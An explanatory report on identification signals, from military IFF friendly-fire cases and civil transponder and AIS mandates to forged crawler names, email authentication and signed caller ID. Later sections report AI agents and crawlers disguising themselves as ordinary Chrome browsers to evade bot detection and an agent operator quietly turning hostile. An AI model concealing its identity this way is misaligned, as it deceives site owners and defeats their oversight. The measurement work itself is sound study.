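U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a failure by the cruiser's crew to back each other up. It does not mention IFF. The Navy nevertheless treated the equipment as a serious problem. One officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was not limited to cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting defects in its ships' main air-defence system.

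### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. A later Wall Street Journal report, summarised by The Aviationist, attributed them to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who had fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwait's airspace.

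Both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Aviationist suggests that wrong codes or a malfunction may have caused the misidentification but points out that neither would explain why the pilot fired. The pilot presumably knew that American aircraft were helping to defend Kuwait, and the procedure would have been to check an unidentified aircraft visually. Until investigators publish their findings, this case is weak evidence about IFF.

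The pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had mistakenly targeted the jet. The military has not said whether anyone used IFF or whether it failed, and the full investigation is still open.

### Faults, wrong codes and expectations

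The causes in the four earlier cases were a broken transponder, a faulty receiver, an outdated instruction about codes, and a real signal that an operator matched to the wrong aircraft. No enemy forged a signal in any of them, so encryption would not have prevented them. In two cases, encryption was part of a system that failed.

Expectations made these faults much more dangerous. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were in battle, the Patriot crew thought a missile was approaching, and the F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft had entered the zone ahead of them. A missing or confusing reply seemed to confirm what they already suspected. The people who shot down the airliner and the Black Hawks also had a signal suggesting that the aircraft were not hostile, but they explained it away or gave it too little weight.

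The pieces of evidence were less independent than they seemed. If a broken IFF receiver leads the crew to label an aircraft "unknown", and that label leads them to interpret its approach as an attack, the approach isn't a separate reason to fire, and a crew that counts it as one will be too confident. Likewise, what a pilot sees when looking at a helicopter isn't separate evidence if the pilot has already heard that it failed an IFF check.

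These cases were selected because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often IFF fails. Investigators seldom write long reports about the many aircraft that IFF identifies correctly, or about crews who hold their fire when a friendly aircraft doesn't answer.

A failed receiver, one of the most dangerous faults, produces the same empty display as an aircraft that doesn't answer. A crew can check for this fault by querying an aircraft they already know is friendly. If that aircraft also appears silent, the crew has no reason to treat the unknown aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility.

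## Transponders in civil aviation and shipping

After the Second World War, civil air traffic controllers adopted IFF technology to keep aircraft apart. They assume that nearly every aircraft is harmless, but they need to know which is which and how high each is flying. Ships later acquired a comparable system. Governments have since made both systems compulsory for many aircraft and ships, and a missing signal means something different where the law requires one than where it is voluntary.

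### From radar replies to broadcasts

Primary radar detects an aircraft by its echo, which gives direction and distance but no identity and usually no reliable altitude. Secondary radar, the civil version of IFF, gets identity and altitude from the aircraft's transponder. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying, began to standardise this system in 1954, basing it on the military Mark X.

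NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the three modes that matter for civil flights:

- **Mode A** returns a four-digit code, which a controller usually assigns for the flight. Pilots can also select 7500 to report a hijacking, 7600 for a failed radio or 7700 for an emergency.
- **Mode C** adds the aircraft's altitude.
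- **Mode S** adds further data, including a 24-bit address that belongs to one particular aircraft.

Airliners also query each other. Their traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) uses the replies of nearby transponders to work out where other aircraft are, and warns the pilots if one comes too close. The version on large airliners can also tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. On 29 September 2006, the transponder on a business jet over the Brazilian Amazon stopped replying to queries without the crew noticing. The jet collided with Gol Flight 1907, a Boeing 737, and neither crew received a warning. All 154 people on the 737 died.

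With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude and speed, without being queried. This is called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In equipment receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them in the cockpit. Ground stations also receive the broadcasts, and they are small enough to fit in places where a radar tower can't.

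Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the counterpart of the aircraft transponder. A moving ship broadcasts its nine-digit identity number, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. Every few minutes it also sends details such as its name and destination, some of which the crew types in. Nearby ships and coastal stations receive these messages directly. Satellites pick them up further out, although in crowded waters many messages overlap and get lost.

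### Who has to transmit

The United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 1 January 2020. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, phased in its AIS requirement by the end of 2004.

| Signal | Who must send it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B Out in the United States | Aircraft above 10,000 feet, and aircraft in or above the airspace around busy airports | Some aircraft without electrical systems, such as balloons and gliders; sensitive government missions; aircraft that a controller tells to stop transmitting |
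| AIS under the IMO's rules | Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic ones, and all passenger ships | Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service; most small boats and many fishing vessels |

Countries can go further than the IMO. The European Union, for instance, requires AIS on its fishing vessels longer than 15 metres.

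Neither ADS-B nor AIS authenticates its messages. A receiver can check that a message arrived intact but not that it came from the aircraft or ship it names, so the address in the message proves no more about the sender than a User-Agent header does. *A Security Evaluation of AIS* (Balduzzi, Pasta and Wilhoit, 2014) showed that an attacker with inexpensive radio equipment could make a nonexistent ship appear on other people's displays.

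Receivers can check a claimed position independently. If several ground stations record when a signal arrives, the differences in arrival time reveal where it came from. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses ADS-B data but also queries the other aircraft's transponder. If the two disagree, it can use the replies instead. Simpler cockpit systems that rely on ADS-B alone can't make this comparison. These checks can expose a false position, but an aircraft that gives its true position under a false name would pass them.

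### How a mandate changes the meaning of silence

Suppose one of the aircraft crossing a region is hostile and has switched off its transponder. How suspicious it looks depends on how many harmless aircraft also send no signal, which depends largely on the law. The figures below are invented.

| Rule in the region | Harmless silent aircraft | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
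| Transponders are optional | 200 light aircraft without one | 0.5% |
| Transponders are compulsory for everyone | 4 aircraft with a fault | 20% |
| Compulsory, but 15 military flights are exempt | 4 with a fault and 15 exempt | 5% |
| The same, but controllers know about the exempt flights in advance | 4 with a fault, after setting aside the exempt flights | 20% |

The hostile pilot behaves the same way in every row of the table. A transponder mandate makes silence more informative because it removes most of the harmless explanations, and an exemption brings some of them back unless controllers know which aircraft are using it. Even under the strictest rule, four out of five silent aircraft just have a fault.

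A transponder mandate also gives controllers a reason to act without first judging the pilot's intent. If an aircraft isn't transmitting when it should be, either it has a technical problem or the pilot is breaking the rules, and controllers need to find out which.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how hard it can be to interpret a missing signal. At 8:56 that morning, hijackers switched off the transponder of American Airlines Flight 77. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), the controller in Indianapolis didn't yet know about the other hijackings and concluded that the plane had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure. This was reasonable, since equipment failures are far more common than hijackings. Controllers searched to the west, along the plane's intended route, while it flew back east towards the Pentagon.

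### Contact and interception

Under ICAO's rules, intercepting a civil aircraft is itself a last resort. A typical response to an unidentified aircraft goes through these steps:

1. Controllers call the aircraft on its expected frequency and on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency. They also check flight plans and ask neighbouring control centres and other pilots whether they know about it.
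2. If that fails, the air force may send fighters. They approach from behind and come close enough to read the aircraft's markings without endangering it.
3. A fighter moves slightly above and ahead of the aircraft, usually on its left, and rocks its wings. It then turns slowly onto a new heading. This means "You have been intercepted, follow me".
4. The civil pilot rocks the aircraft's wings in reply, follows, and tries to make radio contact on 121.5 MHz. Unless controllers say otherwise, the pilot also sets the transponder to 7700.
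5. The fighter either leads the aircraft to an airfield and lowers its own landing gear, which is an instruction to land, or breaks away in a steep climbing turn, which means that the pilot may continue.

The visual signals work even if every radio on the aircraft has failed, but not if the pilot is unconscious. On 4 June 2023 a Cessna Citation stopped answering controllers and flew over Washington. F-16 pilots caught up with it and fired flares to attract attention, but got no response. The plane crashed in Virginia, killing all four people on board. Investigators concluded that the pilot had probably passed out after the cabin lost pressure.

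No step in this sequence authorises the fighter to shoot. In 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter destroyed Korean Air Lines Flight 007 with 269 people on board, ICAO's members agreed to add Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but preserves their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. Ignoring an interception therefore gives the authorities more reason for concern but does not automatically make the aircraft a lawful target.

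### How common silence is at sea

Ships that don't transmit AIS are often called dark vessels, and counting them requires a way to detect ships without their cooperation. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, Nature, 2024) used satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Most came from radar satellites, which can detect metal hulls at night and through cloud. Machine-learning models located the ships and estimated which ones were fishing vessels. The researchers then looked for an AIS signal from each ship's location when the image was taken.

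Of the industrial fishing vessels that satellites detected, 72–76% had no matching public signal. For transport and energy vessels, such as cargo ships, tankers and the ships that serve oil rigs, the share was 21–30%. Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, South-East Asia and Africa. The satellites detected about seven times as many fishing vessels in Asian waters as in European ones, whereas maps based on AIS alone had suggested that the two regions had similar amounts of fishing.

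Vessels counted as "untracked" in this research may have been operating legally. Many were not required to carry AIS, some may have sent messages that no receiver picked up, and others may report to their own government through a private system. The satellites also miss most boats shorter than about 15 metres, so the figures cover little small-scale fishing.

In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) searched AIS records from 2017 to 2019 for gaps of at least 12 hours in fishing vessels' transmissions. To exclude gaps caused by lost messages, they counted only those that began at least 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas with good satellite reception, on vessels that had been transmitting regularly. This left more than 55,000 gaps that looked deliberate, which hid over 4.9 million hours, or up to 6%, of the vessels' activity.

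The gaps clustered near the waters of Argentina and West Africa and in the north-west Pacific, all places where illegal fishing is a known concern. They were also common near the edges of countries' fishing zones and where vessels often transfer their catch to cargo ships, a practice that can disguise where the fish came from. But Welch and colleagues also linked the gaps to two less suspicious motives, hiding good fishing grounds from competitors and hiding from pirates. They inferred from the pattern of messages that a crew had switched AIS off, and the records don't include the reason.

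The two results are compatible because they describe different groups. Most industrial fishing vessels are untracked, so a missing signal from an unknown vessel means little. Vessels that carry AIS seldom go half a day without a signal where reception is good, so a gap in one vessel's record deserves an explanation. The same is true of an unsigned request sent under the name of an operator that always signs.

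### Piracy and sanctions

Under the IMO's guidelines, AIS should always be on while a ship is under way or at anchor, unless the captain believes that transmitting would endanger the ship, for example in waters where pirates operate. The captain may then lawfully switch it off, but should record the reason in the ship's logbook and switch it on again once the danger has passed.

Sanctions authorities see the same gaps as a possible sign of smuggling. In May 2020 the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard published guidance for shipping companies, insurers and banks. The guidance listed disabling or manipulating AIS as a common way to evade sanctions. It acknowledged that safety concerns and poor reception also cause gaps, and it advised companies to investigate a ship's AIS history before doing business with it.

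The two sets of rules can coexist because sanctions guidance treats a gap as a reason to investigate. An insurer can ask for the logbook entry, compare it with reports of pirate attacks and check satellite images. Avoiding pirates is a plausible explanation if a tanker goes silent off Somalia and reappears on its expected route. But a tanker that goes silent near a sanctioned oil terminal and reappears two days later, sitting lower in the water, probably took on oil there.

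Authorities at sea have fewer options with a silent ship than an air force has with a silent aircraft. A warship can radio the ship and watch it, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't list a missing AIS signal as grounds for boarding a foreign ship on the high seas.

### False positions at sea

Once gaps attract suspicion, a smuggler has a reason to keep transmitting but send a false position. In 2023 The New York Times tracked several tankers that did this while carrying Russian oil. One, the Cathay Phoenix, transmitted an AIS position off Japan while satellite images showed it at Kozmino, an oil terminal on Russia's Pacific coast. A company that checked only for gaps in the ship's AIS record would have missed the visit.

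Outsiders can also fake a ship's AIS position without the ship's involvement. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Both ships were still in Odesa, where live webcams showed them at the quay, as Sutton (2021) reported in *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base*. Anyone who trusted the tracks would have believed that two NATO warships had provocatively approached the base.

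Some ships broadcast false positions without their crews' knowledge. AIS takes a ship's position from its satellite navigation receiver, and counterfeit GPS signals transmitted nearby can make that receiver report the wrong position. In *Above Us Only Stars*, C4ADS (2019), a research organisation in Washington, identified 9,883 suspected cases of such interference, which affected 1,311 civilian ships, mostly in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria. Signing AIS messages would expose the invented warship tracks but not these errors, because the real ship would sign the wrong position.

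### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

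The helicopter was not sending ADS-B Out and was not required to. Army procedures called for crews on sensitive missions to use only Modes A and C. This flight was a pilot's annual evaluation, but the Army also counted training at mission sites and along mission routes as sensitive.

The helicopter couldn't have sent ADS-B Out anyway, because its transponder had the wrong settings. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched on Mode S, which should have started the broadcasts. The NTSB thinks they probably did this to make themselves visible near the airport, although Army procedures forbade changing modes in flight. Federal records contained no ADS-B data from the helicopter for the previous two years.

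*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026) reported that seven other helicopters in the same battalion had no recent history of sending ADS-B Out either. The Army did not know of the problem on any of the eight and had no regular check that would have found it. The exemption probably helped hide the fault, since few people would be surprised by silence from a helicopter that was often allowed not to transmit.

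The investigators found that the lack of an ADS-B broadcast from the helicopter did not contribute to the crash. The helicopter's transponder was still replying to radar queries, so the controller could see its position and altitude. The airliner's TCAS also detected it and announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so its crew would have learned nothing more if the helicopter had been broadcasting.

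The NTSB put much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. The FAA had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on warnings about the risk. Controllers also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The instructor on the helicopter told the controller twice that he could see the airliner, but he was probably looking at a different plane. The helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum altitude.

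Better receiving equipment might have prevented the collision. In a simulation, a system using ADS-B In alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." TCAS doesn't announce the other aircraft's position, and when the aircraft is close to the ground, it doesn't issue instructions to climb or descend. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots seldom looked at the tablets on such low flights, and the sound didn't reach their helmets.

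A separate fault, a bad solder joint, made the helicopter's transponder send an incorrect aircraft address. This had no effect that night because no other aircraft in the area was using that address.

### Rule changes since the crash

The FAA soon closed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened. FLYING Magazine reported that the agency also ordered all aircraft in the controlled airspace around the airport to send ADS-B Out, although senators criticised the order's exemptions. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA revised its agreements with the military to require ADS-B Out. A rule from FAA (2026), in force since 23 January 2026, permanently bars nonessential helicopter flights from a designated area near the airport.

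Two more close encounters between helicopters and planes followed, in San Antonio on 27 February and in Burbank, California, on 2 March. The FAA then stopped controllers at busy airports from relying on pilots to keep their distance by sight where helicopters cross the paths of arriving or departing planes. Controllers must now separate the aircraft by radar.

Congress took longer, partly because of a dispute over military aircraft. On 18 November 2026, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that negotiators had agreed on the equipment but not on the military provisions. They settled those on 7 December in a bill called the ROTOR Act. Daleo (2026) reports in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that every aircraft that must send ADS-B Out, including military ones, would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Some smaller aircraft could use portable receivers.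 The vote was still to come, according to Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

The bill would also narrow the exemption for sensitive government missions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) states that routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. The Black Hawk's evaluation flight would presumably not have qualified either. Government auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change.

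An earlier U.S. Senate text would have required agencies to notify air traffic control whenever an aircraft on a sensitive mission would not be transmitting ADS-B Out. The aircraft's position would have stayed hidden from the public, but controllers would have known why there was no signal.

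## How forged and misused signals lose their value

Legal mandates and technical standards can lead more parties to send an identity signal, but dishonest parties may then send it too. Suppose many shops trust the shopping assistant at assistant.example. A thief with stolen card numbers can exploit that trust in three ways.

- **Forgery.** The thief sends requests in the assistant's name without having any connection to it. Forged watermarks, false AIS positions and fighters who pose as civilians are other examples.
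- **Theft.** The thief obtains the assistant's private key and signs requests with it.
- **Misuse.** The thief opens an account with the assistant and tells it to place the orders. The signature is genuine, and the requests really do come from the assistant. Signing requests under a newly registered domain is also misuse.

Signatures stop forgery but do nothing to prevent misuse. They also help little against theft, because a thief with the private key can sign as convincingly as the assistant until the shops stop accepting that key.

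An invented example shows how much this matters. A shop receives 1,000 orders in the assistant's name, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Honest orders | Forged name | Stolen key | Misused account | Fraudulent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop checks only the name | 900 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| The shop requires a valid signature | 900 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 4.3% |
| The forgers open accounts with the assistant | 900 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

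In the last row, every signature check is correct, yet the shop has as much fraud as before. The only gain is that the assistant's operator can now see the fraudulent accounts and close them.

An honest operator can also change. Taylor (2026), who works for the bot-protection company Prosopo, describes an agent that behaves well for six months and then stops because its operator has a new business model. Its name and key stay the same, so a shop that relies on the agent's good record will be slow to notice.

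### Why a reward attracts imitators

Imitating a signal is worthwhile when the benefit of the better treatment it brings, b, is greater than the cost of imitating it, k. If shops offer trusted agents higher limits or skip fraud checks for them, b rises, and more thieves find the signal worth imitating.

As more hostile visitors forge or misuse a signal, a shop learns less from it. If 90% of honest visitors and 5% of hostile ones send the signal, then by Bayes' rule, receiving it lowers the odds that a visitor is hostile by a factor of 18. If 60% of hostile visitors send it, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5.

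The shop should stop rewarding the signal once fraudulent orders cost it more than honest orders earn. Suppose 900 honest orders arrive each month under a trusted name. A shop with a 10% profit margin breaks even when 100 fraudulent orders arrive with them. On gift cards with a 2% margin, it starts to lose money at the nineteenth. No single thief has a reason to hold back to protect the signal, because each one keeps the whole gain from an order while the shop and its honest customers bear the loss of trust.

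A receiver can slow this process by making imitation less rewarding or more expensive. Signatures make it practically impossible to forge an existing name, but registering a new one still costs only a few dollars.

### Harmless species that look poisonous

Biologists have studied a similar process since 1862, when Henry Walter Bates described harmless Amazonian butterflies that resembled distasteful ones. A bird that has eaten a distasteful butterfly avoids others with the same pattern, which also protects the harmless mimics. If mimics become common, a bird that attacks a butterfly with the pattern is more likely to get a good meal, so the pattern protects both species less.

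Jane Brower tested how much imitation a warning signal can withstand, using captive starlings, in *Experimental Studies of Mimicry* (1960). She marked mealworms with a coloured band and made some of them bitter with quinine. The rest, which had the band but no quinine, were the mimics. Even when mimics made up 60% of the banded mealworms, about 80% of the mimics escaped being eaten. When they made up 90%, only 17% escaped.

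If a bitter mealworm is four times as bad for the bird as an edible one is good, the bird should avoid banded mealworms until more than 80% of them are edible.

Trust on the web is likely to collapse much sooner, because a shop loses by believing a false assurance, while a bird suffers by ignoring a genuine warning. A strong poison makes the bird heed the band even if most bands are false, but expensive fraud makes the shop stop trusting the signal early. With a 10% margin, the shop should stop when imitators reach 10%, not 80%.

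The parallel has other limits. A butterfly species needs many generations to evolve a new pattern, while a programmer can change a bot's name in seconds. Sites can also check many crawlers' identities against a published list, which birds can't do with butterflies.

### How many visitors use a crawler's name falsely

A site can look for forged names by comparing a visitor's network address with those its supposed operator uses. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) analysed four weeks of logs from Glasp, a website they founded. Cloudflare, which carries the site's traffic, did not verify 45% of the requests made under the name of Googlebot, Google's search crawler, or 51% of those made under the name ChatGPT-User.

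Hardly any of the unverified requests were clear forgeries. Most came from networks that Google or OpenAI is known to use, and they usually matched a verified request for the same page, so the logs had probably recorded the same visit twice. Only 1.4% of all Googlebot requests and 1.0% of all ChatGPT-User requests were both unverified and from other networks. A site that counted every unverified request as a fake would have overestimated the number of forged ChatGPT-User requests about fiftyfold.

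The figure for Perplexity-User, which fetches pages for Perplexity's users, was 99%. Watanabe and Nakayashiki can't tell whether Perplexity runs the agent on networks missing from their list or other programs use the agent's name.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, examined 40 days of visits to 36 websites run by their university. If at least 90% of the visits under a bot's name came from one network, they treated the rest as possible forgeries. They found possible forgeries under 18 bot names, usually only a handful for each. Googlebot had 33 among 9,103 visits, and the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu had 381 among 15,132. The university blocks some suspected impostors before they reach the logs, so the number of attempts was probably higher.

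In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*, Duane Forrester checked two weeks of logs from his newly launched website. Of 33 requests in the names of AI assistants, 27 came from addresses that the companies do not list. So did 692 of 799 requests in Googlebot's name.

| Source | Traffic | Name | Share of requests or visits that looked false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 36 university websites, February–March 2025 | Googlebot | 0.4% |
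| Watanabe and Nakayashiki | One established website, October–November 2026 | Googlebot | 1.4% |
| Search Engine Journal | One new website, two weeks | Googlebot | 87% |

The new site's small number of real visitors probably explains much of the gap. Suppose every site gets 700 visits from false Googlebots in two weeks. Those visits would make up 1.4% of all visits claiming to be Googlebot on a site that the real Googlebot visits 50,000 times, but 87% on a site that it visits 107 times. The share of false names therefore depends on the site's popularity as well as the number of impostors, so no single rate applies to the whole web.

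Security companies can compare traffic across many sites, but they also sell protection against forged requests. HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of requests using AI crawlers' names were false. DataDome recorded 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026. The most frequently forged name was Meta-ExternalAgent, one of Meta's crawlers, with 16.4 million false requests. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of forgery, at nearly 2.4%.

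These averages can hide concentrated abuse. In August 2026 GreyNoise, a company that monitors automated scanning of the internet, reported that scanners at the same 824 addresses were using six forged AI crawler names. None of the addresses was on the lists published by the four companies the scanners impersonated. One of the names, Google-Extended, appeared in 263,849 sessions. Google uses that name only as a setting in robots.txt and has no crawler that sends it, so the name was forged in all of those sessions.

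### Agents that look like ordinary browsers

An imitator can pass for an ordinary visitor by giving a browser's name, but an agent that identifies itself as Chrome may actually be running in Chrome.

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six of 30 prominent agents explicitly used browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local networks. Only seven published both a stable name and a list of addresses that sites could use to verify them.

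In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visitor different details, such as a different home town for the same fictional person. They then asked web-searching chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to work out which visitor had collected them. Of the 18 chatbots that returned such details, six, including xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen, gave at least some that the sites had served only to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers.

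This doesn't prove that all six companies ran disguised crawlers, because a chatbot can get its information from another company. Ten of the chatbots returned details that the sites had served to search engine crawlers, often those of other companies.

Agents that operate a browser are also hard to detect. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven of them book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one of the seven. Their own classifier recognised all seven by their behaviour, but it was trained on examples from the same agents and tasks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

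### What a name is worth

The benefit b that an agent gets from using a browser's name can be measured. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested the same pages under 16 identities, changing nothing else about the program. They got usable results from 4,705 of the web's most popular sites. The table shows how many of those sites refused each name but admitted the same program when it identified itself as Chrome.

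| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox, another browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

The program falsely identified itself as other operators' bots, and its address was not on those operators' lists. Sites treated it worse when it used a famous bot's name than when it used an unknown one. The researchers then asked Anthropic's real Claude-User, which uses a published address, to fetch 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation, and it received 77% of them. For most of these pages, the sites had apparently objected to the unproven claim of identity rather than to Claude-User itself.

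Forgery is consistent with this pattern but doesn't fully explain it. A site that has met many false Googlebots has good reason to refuse any it can't verify. But sites also refused python-requests, the default name of a common programming tool, 23.1% of the time, and an impostor would gain no special trust by using that name. Many sites evidently refuse any automated visitor they recognize unless they have a reason to admit it.

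Some sites admit only full browsers, so they would have refused a simple program under any name. But when the same program identified itself as Chrome instead of using an AI name, 61% of the refusals disappeared on a university network and 69% on a home connection. An honest operator without a published list of addresses therefore loses access by naming its agent. Chen and colleagues argue that signed requests would help such operators prove who they are, although their experiment didn't test any.

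### Email authentication and the Gmail rules

Email has had a forgery problem for decades, since a sender can write any address in the "From" line. Three standards address this. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a signature that the receiver checks against a key published by the domain. DMARC tests whether at least one of these checks succeeded for the domain in the "From" line. The owner can use DMARC to ask receivers to reject mail that fails, send it to the spam folder or take no action.

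Google began to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules in February 2024. Anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them and publish a DMARC policy, though the policy can request no action. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says enforcement became stricter in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

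The rules changed how honest companies send mail. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both figures describe the same change, about 140 billion still arrived. Valimail sells email authentication, so it benefits from the rules. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, 5.26% of the messages Cloudflare scanned came from domains without a DMARC policy, down from 6.54% a year earlier.

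Phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, also pass these checks. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing messages to businesses in 2020 and early 2021 passed DMARC. The security company Darktrace later found much higher rates in its customers' mail. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reports that 62% of 17.8 million phishing messages passed, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* gives a rate of 70% for phishing detected in 2025.

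Combining these figures with the pass rates of other mail roughly shows how the signal's value has changed. TechnologyChecker's figure of 89% for email in general serves as the later pass rate for other mail.

| | Phishing that passes | Other mail that passes | If a message passes, the odds of phishing | If it doesn't pass, the odds of phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 10.4% | Less than 50% | Fall by a factor of up to 4.8 | Rise by a factor of less than 1.8 |
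| 2025–26 | 70% | 89% | Fall by a factor of 1.3 | Rise by a factor of 2.7 |

A pass used to be fairly good evidence that a message was honest, but it is now very little evidence. A failure has become stronger evidence against a message because fewer honest senders fail. The figures come from different companies' mail, and Darktrace can count only the phishing it detects, so the exact factors are uncertain.

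Phishers can pass email authentication by registering and authenticating their own domain, or by using an account with a large email provider, so they don't need to forge an address. *PiMRef* (2025), a paper on phishing detection, found that only 10% of messages in PhishPot, a public collection of phishing mail, forged the sender's address. The rest relied on the reader believing a false claim elsewhere in the message.

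Refusing unauthenticated mail led most large senders to authenticate, and made it much harder for forgers to send mail from a bank's exact address if the bank asks receivers to reject forgeries. But these figures are not evidence that people now receive less phishing.

### Signed caller ID

Telephone fraudsters often display a false number, such as one from the victim's area. The United States required large telephone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021 on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The caller's phone company signs the call, and the recipient's company checks the signature.

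The signature includes one of three grades. An A means that the phone company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. A B means that the company knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means only that it knows where the call entered its network. The value of an A therefore depends on how carefully the company checks its customers.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary election. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had signed them with an A, using its own genuine signature to vouch for the false number. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty to the Federal Communications Commission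 (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies.

The volume of automated calls barely changed after signing began. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, including wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period, but the agency was also taking action against companies that carried illegal calls, so we can't attribute all of the drop to signing. Phone fraud also continues. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) found that phishing by voice call rose by 20% from the first to the second quarter of 2026.

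American phone companies can't refuse all unsigned calls without blocking many honest ones, because calls can lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that fewer than half of the calls in its 2024 data were still signed on arrival. The FCC instead requires phone companies to refuse traffic from any provider missing from its register of companies with a plan against robocalls. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 providers from the register. This approach targets companies that ignore the rules without punishing callers for somebody else's old equipment.

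Since October 2024, French phone companies have had to cut off calls that display a French number without valid authentication. Calls from abroad that displayed a French mobile number were difficult to judge, because genuine customers also make such calls when they travel.

### The browser padlock

Browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any HTTPS site. The padlock indicated only an encrypted connection to the right domain, but in a 2017 survey by the security company PhishLabs, more than 80% of respondents believed that a green padlock showed that a site was legitimate or safe.

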